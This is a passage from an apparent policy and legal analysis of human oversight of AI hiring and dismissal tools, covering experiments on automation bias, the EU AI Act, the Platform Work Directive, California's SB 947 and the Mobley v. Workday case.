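- Article 14 concentrates on technical measures and neglects organisational ones, so the blame may fall on the recruiter, the weakest person in the chain.
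- Explanations can backfire. People tend to treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without reading it closely, and may trust a faulty system more as a result.
- The Act doesn't require that overseers have enough time.

The last gap, the lack of an explicit time requirement, is the most serious for hiring. Corrêa and colleagues accept that a law covering everything from biometric systems to recruitment can't set a number of minutes, but argue that it could have required enough time for the system in question. The duty to provide "necessary support" may already cover this, and an authority could enforce it that way. But without a clear rule, employers will learn what counts as too little time only when an authority or a court objects.

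They recommend that vendors and employers agree on oversight measures before first use, and that employers tell overseers when to intervene and how long to take. An employer could also require recruiters to check an application before seeing its score. This may not be possible if the product displays the score first, so the employer has to ask before buying.

### Two reviewers and 2,000 applications

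Suppose the warehouse company opens a new site and receives 2,000 applications for twenty jobs. The software ranks them and proposes the top 100 for interview. The company assigns two recruiters to oversee the software for four hours each. Together they have eight hours, or 14.4 seconds per application.

In that time, a recruiter can open a file and read the score and the most recent job title. She may be well trained and have full authority to override the ranking, but she won't find a reason to do so. If the two recruiters spend five minutes on each of 60 applications, they have only 5.6 seconds for each of the others. The log would record 2,000 approvals in a single day, which is the kind of evidence that Laux and Ruschemeier expect experts to look for.

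The company could use the same eight hours differently, by having the recruiters check the tool instead of glancing at every applicant:

| Task | Files | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tool's known limits and agree on what a good application contains | – | 20 minutes |
| Read applications drawn at random from below the cut | 40 | 200 minutes |
| Read applications from below the cut with features the tool often misreads, such as foreign diplomas | 20 | 100 minutes |
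| Read applications drawn at random from the proposed 100 | 20 | 100 minutes |
| Compare their judgements with the scores and decide what to do | – | 60 minutes |

The recruiters read the 80 applications in mixed order, without knowing which ones the software rejected. For each, they record whether they would interview the person and give a reason from the file, such as "has never supervised anyone". They see the scores only after they have finished. The 20 applications from the proposed list show them the standard applicants have to meet. Without these, they might judge the rejected applications against an ideal candidate.

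The targeted files matter because a random sample can miss a small group. If 200 of the 1,900 rejected applicants have foreign diplomas, a random draw of 40 would contain about four of them, too few to reveal a pattern. But the targeted files can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because the recruiters chose files where they expected mistakes.

The company also has to decide in advance what result would lead it to suspend the tool. Suppose the rule is to pause if the recruiters would have interviewed three or more of the 40 random rejections. That would trigger a pause about 5% of the time if the software wrongly rejects 2% of the people below the cut, and about 78% of the time if it wrongly rejects 10%, or 190 people. Even finding no errors among the 40 files is compatible with an error rate of about 7%, or some 130 people.

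Either recruiter should be able to pause the tool and hold all rejections without a manager's approval. A manager could lift the pause, but would have to record why. The company also needs a plan for handling applications during a pause, because reading all 2,000 at five minutes each would take 167 hours. If nobody has set aside that time, a recruiter who pauses the tool will face pressure to restart it.

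Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires this procedure, but it would give the company evidence for each of the five abilities. The 80 written judgements show that the recruiters considered real applications, the comparison with the scores shows how they interpret the output, and the rule on pausing shows that they can stop the system. A log of 2,000 files approved at 14.4 seconds each would be longer but would provide much less evidence of these abilities.

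Sampling isn't enough under Article 22 of the GDPR. The recruiters read 60 of the 1,900 applications below the cut, so the company would still need one of the article's exceptions for the other 1,840.

It could also make the applications quicker to read. If applicants filled in a one-page form covering only the licence, supervisory experience and available shifts, a recruiter might judge each application properly in 90 seconds. All 2,000 would then take 50 hours, or about three working days for each of the two recruiters. The company could still use the software to check their judgements afterwards, but would no longer need it to decide which applications the recruiters read.

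## What happens when people review AI recommendations

The sampling procedure for the warehouse company's 2,000 applications works only if its recruiters can tell when the software is wrong. The AI Act's oversight duties and the GDPR's test of meaningful involvement rest on the same assumption. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people advice of known quality, some of it biased or wrong, and recording how they used it.

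The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) examined common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions and judged many of them too optimistic. It warned that organisations that accept these assumptions uncritically risk setting up oversight that fails to protect people's rights. Experiments on hiring support this warning. In one, people followed biased advice almost regardless of what it recommended, but in another, professionals overrode advice even though following it would have earned them more money.

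### Choosing candidates with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States recruited through an online platform for paid studies. Few were experienced recruiters. The largest group, 39%, said they had a small amount of experience hiring or managing people.

Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four CVs belonged to qualified men, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. Names and membership of organizations such as a Black student union indicated race. The fifth candidate had the wrong experience for the job. The researchers generated the CVs with a chatbot, had other people rate them, and kept those with similar ratings, so the four qualified candidates were about equally good.

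Participants chose first without advice, and then three more times with recommendations that the researchers had made up. One set was unbiased, one moderately biased and one severely biased. For the moderate bias, the researchers either copied or reversed the rates at which three language models had preferred white candidates. The severely biased set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

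The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager, were:

| What the tool recommended | Chance that a participant chose both white candidates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| One white candidate and one other | 49% |
| More often the white candidates | 75% |
| Always the white candidates | 90% |
| More often the other candidates | 25% |
| Always the other candidates | 9% |

Participants favoured neither group when they had no advice or even-handed advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices didn't differ significantly from the tool's. They differed significantly only when the bias was severe, and then by about 10 percentage points in these jobs.

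The 90% figure needs careful reading because participants had to pick three of four qualified people, which always left at least one place for a candidate who wasn't white. Each white candidate's individual chance of an interview was about 95% and each of the others' was about 55%, compared with about 75% for everyone without the tool. The 40-point gap is still very large for candidates with equivalent CVs.

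The design also gave participants little chance to catch the bias, because each saw only two biased lists. When four candidates are equally good, a list that recommends two white men isn't evidence of bias, and even a very alert recruiter would have no reason to change it. Suppose a tool recommends the white pair in 75% of vacancies, while a fair tool would do so in half. A recruiter who fills eight vacancies should expect to see the white pair recommended six times, but a fair tool would have about a 14% chance of recommending them at least that often. Over 40 vacancies, she should expect to see it 30 times, and a fair tool would have about a one in a thousand chance of reaching that number. The employer's records cover many recruiters' vacancies, so it can detect the pattern long before any one recruiter can.

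Participants' opinions of the tool were a poor guide to how much it influenced them. Those who said its recommendations were unimportant shifted by only 4 points on average when a severely biased tool followed the stereotype, recommending white men for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones. They shifted by 49 points when the tool reversed the stereotype. They may have recognised the familiar bias but missed the unfamiliar one. Managers who say in surveys that they don't rely on their software could be just as mistaken.

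Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that experienced recruiters might behave differently, and that other formats, such as scores, need testing. They excluded the 15% of original trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, so the remaining trials were those in which participants were more attentive.

### Professionals in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the hiring part, the applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, and a good hire was someone who solved many sums.

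The researchers then trained two models to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score, and the "generic" model also used gender and nationality. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced accuracy from 91% to 85%. Both models were random forests, an older technique that combines many decision trees, so the results are weak evidence of how people respond to a language model that argues for its recommendation in fluent prose.

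In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals, half from HR and half from banking, each compared 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. HR participants earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. The bankers decided whom to lend to in a similar game about repaying money. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third the generic one. Those with a model saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, and the researchers told them whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

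Participants made little use of the advice. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair model no more than the discriminatory one. Participants with AI earned no more than their colleagues without it, and most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation.

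But the advice still changed the results. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and the generic model led to discrimination against women and Italians. So a tool that people mostly disregard can change the average outcome, because its small effects all go in the same direction.

The professionals had stated beforehand which characteristics they preferred. Italians and Germans each tended to favour their own nationality, and these preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it. The researchers had worried that a fair recommendation might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely by giving them a baseline to adjust from, but found no sign of this.

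The Commission's accounts of this experiment give opposite impressions, though both are accurate. In March 2024, EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission team that works on new approaches to policy, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". In January 2025, EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not it was fair, and that oversight may perpetuate discrimination. The professionals relied on the models very little, and to the same extent whether or not the advice was fair.

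The stakes were small, since HR participants earned about €6 on average. The applicants also seem to have come from the group whose data trained the models, and the researchers kept no separate test set, so the models' advantage would probably shrink with new applicants. Speed at addition is also easier to define than what makes a good warehouse supervisor.

### Recruiters with a better or worse tool

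Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether people pay less attention as their AI tool improves. He hired 181 freelance recruiters, at an average of $40 an hour, to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software engineering job, judging them only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew the right answer for each one.

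The recruiters worked without a tool, or with one that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time. They knew roughly how accurate their tool was. Everyone judged four applications alone, then eight with the assigned tool, and learned after each of these whether the decision had been correct. The results cover the last 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

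| Tool | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a statistically clear difference. The two groups' accuracy on yes-or-no decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. On a 10-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were, the group with the 75% tool scored about 0.2 points higher, which was on the edge of statistical significance.

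Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model in which a recruiter can either accept the tool's answer or make the effort to check it. Suppose checking always gives her the right answer, but she thinks it is worth the effort only if it improves her accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. If the tool puts the chance that a candidate is good at 90%, she accepts its answer and is wrong one time in ten. If it puts the chance at 70%, she checks and gets the answer right. A more precise tool gives more predictions like the first, so she checks less often and can make more mistakes than she would with a less precise tool.

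In the model, a recruiter who makes the effort is always right. In the experiment, recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, so more effort did not guarantee a better decision. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the group with the 85% tool would have done far better by accepting every recommendation. He also doubts that the headline result would replicate. The descriptions of the two tools differed in several words (for example, "very well" and "well") and in the percentage, so it is unclear what caused the difference in behaviour.

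Popular accounts have overstated the finding. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. In the table, the group with the 85% tool was two points more accurate than the group without one, though that gap may also be due to chance.

The recruiters knew that the near-perfect tool had been right in more than 99% of earlier cases, but they still rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Nearly every rejection was a mistake. Less experienced recruiters gained about 17 points of accuracy from the tool and experienced ones about 11, because experienced recruiters were more inclined to trust their own judgement.

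### Why people follow biased advice and reject good advice

The American participants followed advice up to 90% of the time, while the European professionals followed it about 55% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the tasks. The four qualified candidates in the American experiment were equally good, so only the recommendation distinguished them, and following it did not mean passing over a better candidate. The European applicants differed in age, education and income. The professionals had also just written down which of these mattered to them, and they saw their preferences in a table before seeing any recommendations.

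People seem to lean on advice when they have no strong view and resist it when they do. This fits both results and would explain why the experienced recruiters gained less from the near-perfect tool. But it is a guess, because the experiments differ in other ways, including country, pay and profession.

People did not reliably tell good advice from bad in any of the three experiments. They passed on a bias they couldn't see, or they overrode sound advice because they preferred their own answer. A log full of overrides therefore doesn't prove good oversight, because the recruiter's overrides may have made the results worse.

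### When an override improves the decision

In a yes-or-no decision, an override either corrects a mistake or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study who used the 85% accurate tool overrode about 26 of every 100 recommendations and ended up about 11 percentage points less accurate than the tool alone. They must therefore have corrected about 8 mistakes and introduced about 18 new ones per 100 recommendations.

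This was better than overriding at random, which would have corrected about 4 mistakes, since the tool was wrong only 15% of the time. But overrides improve the total only if more than half of them are right, and about 30% of these were. The estimate is rough, and the same arithmetic for the 75% tool implies that recruiters caught 95% of its errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time on their own. The rate at which Dell'Acqua reports that group followed the tool may not simply measure how often they agreed with it.

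Suppose a recruiter is right in 72% of cases, the tool is right in 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 decisions, she will be right and the tool wrong in about 11, and the tool will be right and she wrong in about 24. If she follows her own opinion whenever they disagree, only about 30% of her overrides will be correct. As long as their mistakes are unrelated, her overrides help only where she is more accurate than the tool.

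A recruiter can be less accurate than the software overall and still be better at judging some kinds of application. Suppose the software handles 1,000 applications and is right on 90% of the 900 ordinary ones but only 40% of the 100 with foreign diplomas, which makes it 85% accurate overall. The recruiter is right on 72% of both kinds.

| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The recruiter decides every case | 720 |
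| The software decides every case | 850 |
| The recruiter decides the 100 with foreign diplomas, the software the rest | 882 |

To use the third arrangement, the employer has to know where the software is weak. The targeted sample of rejected applications is meant to find those weaknesses. Telling recruiters to "use their judgement" on all 1,000 applications would lose most of the benefit.

In the EU, the third arrangement would require an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR for the 900 applications that software decides. The employer could stay outside the article by having a recruiter decide all 1,000, but this would lead to 162 more mistakes if she trusted her own view each time. The law doesn't require the most accurate process, and rejected applicants may value a human reading for reasons other than accuracy. But an employer can't assume that more human involvement means better selection.

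Accuracy is also the wrong measure for some corrections. The European generic model was more accurate partly because it used gender and nationality, so an employer who followed it would have discriminated. An overseer who departed from its recommendations to treat women fairly might have hired people who were slower at adding numbers and still have done her job. The employer therefore has to tell overseers whether to look for factual errors, unfair patterns or both.

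### Which remedies have worked

The clearest improvement came from changing the tool. In the European experiment, replacing the generic model with the fair one removed the gender bias, while human review of the generic model did not. Nationality bias remained because the professionals were themselves biased by nationality. Wilson and colleagues also prioritize making the systems fair, and note that independent audits of hiring tools are very rare. In a commentary for Brookings, an American think tank, members of the same team call for rules that cover unintentional as well as intentional harm, and for funding for impact assessments.

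The European researchers warned professionals using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed it as often as the others followed the model described as fair. Everyone who used the generic model was warned, so the experiment can't show what effect the warning had. Still, the result gives no evidence that a vendor can meet the duty on automation bias with a one-sentence warning on the log-in screen.

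The evidence on training is less clear. Before choosing candidates, half of the American participants took an implicit association test, which employers use in courses on unconscious bias. It measured how quickly they linked racial groups with social status. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect also concerned which jobs people thought suited which candidates, whatever the tool recommended, so it isn't good evidence that the test helps people resist a biased tool. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the effect came from participants choosing them less often for low-status jobs. Participants also chose candidates right after the test, while recruiters usually take such a course months before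 the decisions it is meant to improve.

Explanations have mixed effects on how people use AI recommendations. The European professionals saw how much each characteristic added to an applicant's grade and still made little use of the advice, though the experiment had no group without explanations for comparison. In their review of earlier research, Wilson and colleagues find that explanations can reduce over-reliance, depending on the type of explanation and often on the task. In one experiment they cite, explanations were more valuable when the task was difficult.

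Noticing the bias seems to help. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which 260 participants received recommendations that favoured German or Turkish candidates and relied on them less once they noticed the bias. Since a recruiter can't see a moderate bias in eight vacancies, the employer could show her how often the software selects each group across all its vacancies. She would then know which group the software might be favouring, although she still couldn't tell which individual recommendations were wrong.

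Dell'Acqua's recruiters learned after each of their first 12 decisions whether they had been right, and they could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Their overrides of the better tool still had poor results, though 12 decisions is little practice. The European professionals got no feedback, and in follow-up interviews 13 of them asked for it, along with clearer guidance on when to override. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of fairness if the two conflicted. That limits what training individuals can do and suggests that the employer's instructions matter at least as much.

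Dell'Acqua suggests that companies might do better with a less accurate tool that keeps people alert, but his figures support this only weakly. Recruiters with the 75% accurate tool were right 75% of the time, which is no better than the tool alone and 10 points worse than accepting every recommendation from the 85% tool. It would be more practical to keep the better tool and have it flag its low-confidence recommendations. According to the recruiters' instructions, the 15% it got wrong were mostly close calls, so their extra seconds would help most there.

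If the European professionals hadn't seen applicants' gender and nationality, they couldn't have favoured people like themselves. But a recruiter who can't see names can't notice that the software keeps recommending white men. An employer could hide such details from the person who judges the applications and give them to someone else, who checks the results for patterns and takes no part in the decisions.

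None of the three experiments tested the remedy that Corrêa and colleagues recommend, having recruiters record their own view before they see the score. The experiments also did not make participants justify their choices to another person. Recording a view first would stop the recommendation from acting as a tie-breaker, as it did in the American experiment. It might also make people stick to poor judgements, as the European professionals may have done after stating their preferences. Employers who adopt this remedy should check their results against the software's rather than assume that an independent view is better.

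### Giving the reviewer better evidence

AI can also help a decision-maker without recommending anything. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment firm that was filling real jobs. According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the firm received 70,884 applications, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and standardised test results, then made the hiring decisions.

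Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive a job offer than those whom humans interviewed. The abstract of the 2025 version, reproduced in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports that 18% more applicants started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days, so the extra people hired stayed about as often as the others. The 2026 version reports no fall in the productivity of the workers hired.

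Jabarian and Henkel found from the transcripts that the AI's interviews were more consistent than the human ones while still adapting to each applicant, and that this was associated with more information relevant to hiring. Some of the differences between candidates' results come from who interviewed them, and an AI that asks everyone about the same things reduces that noise. The recruiter gets a fuller record without a ready-made conclusion to agree or disagree with. Jabarian and Henkel reported in the 2025 version that the result contradicted professional recruiters' forecasts.

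eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones, and that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI's interviews. The extra review time may be part of why the arrangement worked. The experiment provides no evidence about how well the process would work if a company used the same AI interviewer to save time and also had it score the answers.

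The experiment varied who conducted the interviews, but recruiters made the decisions in every group, so it can't show whether they chose better than software would have with the same interviews and test results. Thirty days is also a short time to judge a hire, and the published averages don't show whether every group of applicants benefited. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that a fluent conversation can reward a communication style unrelated to the job, and recommends checking separately whether equivalent answers get consistent treatment and whether the process accommodates disability and language differences. If the AI's questions put some applicants at a disadvantage, a recruiter reading the transcript will see a weak answer and may not be able to tell why.

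## Rules that apply however much the tool influenced the decision

Most of the laws so far depend on how much a score or ranking contributed to a decision, which outsiders can seldom check. Some legislators and courts have tried to avoid this question by reserving certain decisions for humans, entitling the affected person to reasons and a review, or holding companies liable for unequal results. But it often comes up again, usually when somebody has to prove a case.

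### Closing a courier's account

The clearest EU rule reserving decisions for people covers platform work, where companies such as Uber and Deliveroo organise jobs through an app. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". This applies however accurate the software is and whatever else the company considered.

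Suppose fraud software flags a courier at two in the morning for lending his account to someone else. The platform can't let the software lock him out, even just until the office opens, because temporary suspensions are also on the list of decisions a human must make. It has to keep someone on duty overnight or accept the risk of leaving the account active for a few hours.

The directive doesn't define what taking a decision involves. It sets no minimum time, and an employee who confirmed 300 suspensions in an hour would average 12 seconds on each. It also doesn't require the person deciding to hear the courier first. Article 10 requires the people who oversee and evaluate the systems to have competence, training and authority, but it doesn't expressly extend this to whoever closes the account. A court could borrow the test of meaningful involvement from Article 22 of the GDPR, under which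 Uber lost in Amsterdam despite having two reviewers, but the directive doesn't require it to.

A platform could also leave a courier's account open but stop sending orders. That is probably a restriction, or at least equally harmful. It is much less certain that cutting the courier's orders by half would be either.

Other parts of Article 10 go further than the AI Act. Platforms must employ enough people for effective oversight, and must not dismiss or discipline them for exercising it. At least every two years, platforms and workers' representatives must together evaluate how decisions "taken or supported" by the platforms' systems affect workers, including equal treatment. If platforms find a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed someone's rights, they must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it.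 Because the evaluation concerns the effects of decisions, a platform could complete it without testing whether its overseers catch wrong alerts, although such a test would be sensible to include.

Data protection authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines up to the highest GDPR level, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

### Where the directive applies so far

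Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and most did not. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November, and eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. Lithuania also met the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on the news site EUobserver, lists the same four countries and reports that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

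The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it. A courier in Berlin can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, but not yet on the rule that a person, not software, must make any decision to close his account.

The European Commission can take member states that miss a directive's deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, but this is slow. Human Rights Watch notes that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over the whistle-blower directive, which member states should have implemented by December 2021.

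The change could also hurt some workers. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute warns that Czechia could use the new law as a Trojan horse to weaken labour law in other sectors. The directive forbids member states from using it to justify lowering protections for platform workers, but that clause doesn't mention other workers.

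The warehouse company isn't a digital labour platform, so none of this protects its supervisor. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management for workers in general, under which only people could make decisions such as dismissals and changes in pay. Parliament can't propose the directive itself, but the Commission has to give reasons if it declines. Earlier that month, the Commission had included algorithmic management in its consultation of unions and employers on a planned Quality Jobs Act.

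### Dismissals in California

California's Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", sets rules for ordinary employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer must never rely solely on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

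Because the act defines neither "solely" nor "primarily", it still depends partly on measuring the software's influence. An employer can never dismiss someone based solely on the software's output, but its duty to corroborate that output depends on how much it relied on it. The legislature dealt with this difficulty by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that a system was used to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

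The person who corroborates the output can use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. But the act also accepts the data that went into the output as corroboration, which is a serious weakness. Suppose software at the warehouse recommends dismissing a worker because his scanner was idle for 20 minutes on nine occasions. A manager finds the nine gaps in the scanner records and confirms the recommendation. She has confirmed the number of gaps but not their cause, because the records don't show that a conveyor jammed on six of those occasions. The conveyor's maintenance log or a conversation with the worker would have given her a reason to reject the output.

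An employer that relies primarily on software to dismiss an employee must give the employee a separate written notice with the decision. The employer must state in it that it relied primarily on the software, that a person corroborated the output, and whom the employee can contact. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the software used.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, and the penalty is $500 per violation. A company that broke the rule in 100 dismissals would owe $50,000 in penalties if each counted as one violation, which may be less than it would pay people to investigate the dismissals. Officials can also seek court orders and punitive damages. The act doesn't apply where a collective agreement explicitly waives it and provides its own protections against algorithmic management.

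According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, evaluations, promotions and independent contractors. The act he signed requires a manager to look into a dismissal but still lets software reject a job applicant without anyone reviewing the application. California's privacy rules would treat that rejection as an automated decision but wouldn't require a person to make it.

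### Reasons and a second look

Rules that require a human to make a decision leave the company to organise that human's work. A right to reasons, by contrast, belongs to the person who lost the job, and she can use it without knowing what happened inside the company.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer, such as an employer, makes a decision about them "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems that run critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly seriously, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

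The right applies whether or not a person took part in the decision, so it is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. A finalist whom the manager met and turned down can use it. So can the applicant ranked 140th, and the employer would have to tell her that the recruiter read only the first thirty files.

How far the right extends to minor inputs is uncertain. Under recital 171, it applies where a decision is based "mainly" upon the output, but that word isn't in the article. If a score was one of five factors, the decision was based partly on it, which is enough under the article's ordinary meaning but not under the recital's. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to contradict them, so an employer could argue for the narrower reading.

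Article 86 also sets no deadline for the explanation and doesn't entitle the applicant to a new decision. It applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If the vendor has successfully claimed that its tool is exempt from the high-risk rules, the applicant has no right to an explanation, even though they never saw the vendor's classification. Because the right depends on the high-risk list, it is also unlikely to be useful before the list takes effect for employment in December 2027.

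Platform workers will have stronger protection under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, which covers any decision that an automated system has "taken or supported", provided the system is used for decisions that significantly affect workers. The system's output doesn't have to be the main factor, because even one factor among five supports a decision. The platform must name a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the facts. For suspensions, closures, refused payments and other serious decisions, it must supply written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

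The worker can also demand a review, and the platform must give a precise, adequately justified written answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it or offer compensation.

These two deadlines conflict if "the decision" means the original one. If a platform closes a courier's account on 1 March and he asks for a review on the 8th, the platform has until 22 March to reply, but it should have corrected any infringement by the 15th. National legislators could avoid this by counting the correction period from the outcome of the review.

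The directive also doesn't require a different person to do the review, so the employee who closed the account could reread his own reasons and send them back in more detail. Article 11 excludes people who count as business users under the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms, which covers traders who reach consumers through a platform and has its own rules on reasons and complaints. A platform that treats its couriers as independent businesses can therefore argue that Article 11 doesn't apply to them, but a person must still make the decision to close their accounts.

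### Liability for unequal results

An explanation of why one applicant was rejected can't show that a tool rejects a whole group more often, and a recruiter handling a few vacancies can't see this either. Under the theory of disparate impact in American discrimination law, a selection practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody meant it to. The Supreme Court established this in 1971, in a case against a power company that required a school diploma and test scores for jobs that didn't need them.

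Suppose screening software considers 1,000 applicants, 600 white and 400 Black.

| | Applicants | Passed by the software | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Black | 400 | 80 | 20% |

The Black applicants' rate is two thirds of the white applicants' rate. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. Courts also ask whether the gap could be due to chance. With these numbers, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. If the software had passed nine of 30 white applicants and four of 20 Black applicants, the rates would not change, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

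The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win by pointing to an alternative that works as well and discriminates less.

A fair final result doesn't excuse an unfair earlier stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test to decide who could be considered for promotion. About 54% of the Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of the white candidates. The agency then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones, and argued that this defeated the discrimination claim. The Supreme Court disagreed, because those who had failed the test never got the chance to compete. A company can therefore still be liable to people its software removed, even if a manager carefully corrects the biased shortlist she receives.

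Now suppose the software screens nobody out, and its score is one of five equal inputs to a total. The company recalculates the totals without the score and finds that it would have selected 160 white applicants and 100 Black ones, or 27% and 25% of each group. The score moved 20 Black applicants off the list and 20 white ones onto it. It changed 40 decisions in 1,000, an actual influence of 4%, but it turned a nearly even result into a gap that a court would take seriously.

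Disparate impact law sets no minimum for how much a tool must influence a decision, but applicants must still show that the practice they challenge caused the disparity. This requires comparing decisions with and without the tool's output, as when measuring its influence, but for groups instead of individuals. When the inputs to an employer's decisions can't be separated, federal race and sex discrimination law allows applicants to challenge the whole process as one practice, so the employer doesn't benefit from mixing them.

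Disparate-impact liability doesn't cover errors that affect all groups equally. If the software misreads one CV in ten at random, the people it wrongly rejects have no disparate-impact claim. Indirect discrimination, a similar concept in EU law, has the same limit.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of this theory against hiring software is a case against the vendor Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its platform and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

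Workday's first defence was that it only supplies software and the federal statutes apply to employers. Those statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have handed over to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether a person or a program carries out the function.

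She had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know about the design couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agency liability, it seemed that nobody would be. Seven months earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had closed a similar gap between SCHUFA and the banks, also by holding the company that calculates the score responsible.

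The agency theory still depends partly on how much the tool influences the decision. It worked for Mobley because he alleged that Workday's software takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employer's own criteria "in a rote way". A vendor whose customers use its software only to filter applicants by licence would have a better defence. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact.

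In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over forty so that they could join the age claim. Workday objected that employers use its recommendations differently. The court replied that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a common question, "regardless of the degree" to which particular employers give weight to its output. This is the clearest judicial statement in the case that influence needn't be measured first, but the court made it at an early stage, under a lenient standard of proof, and said that a closer look at the evidence would follow.

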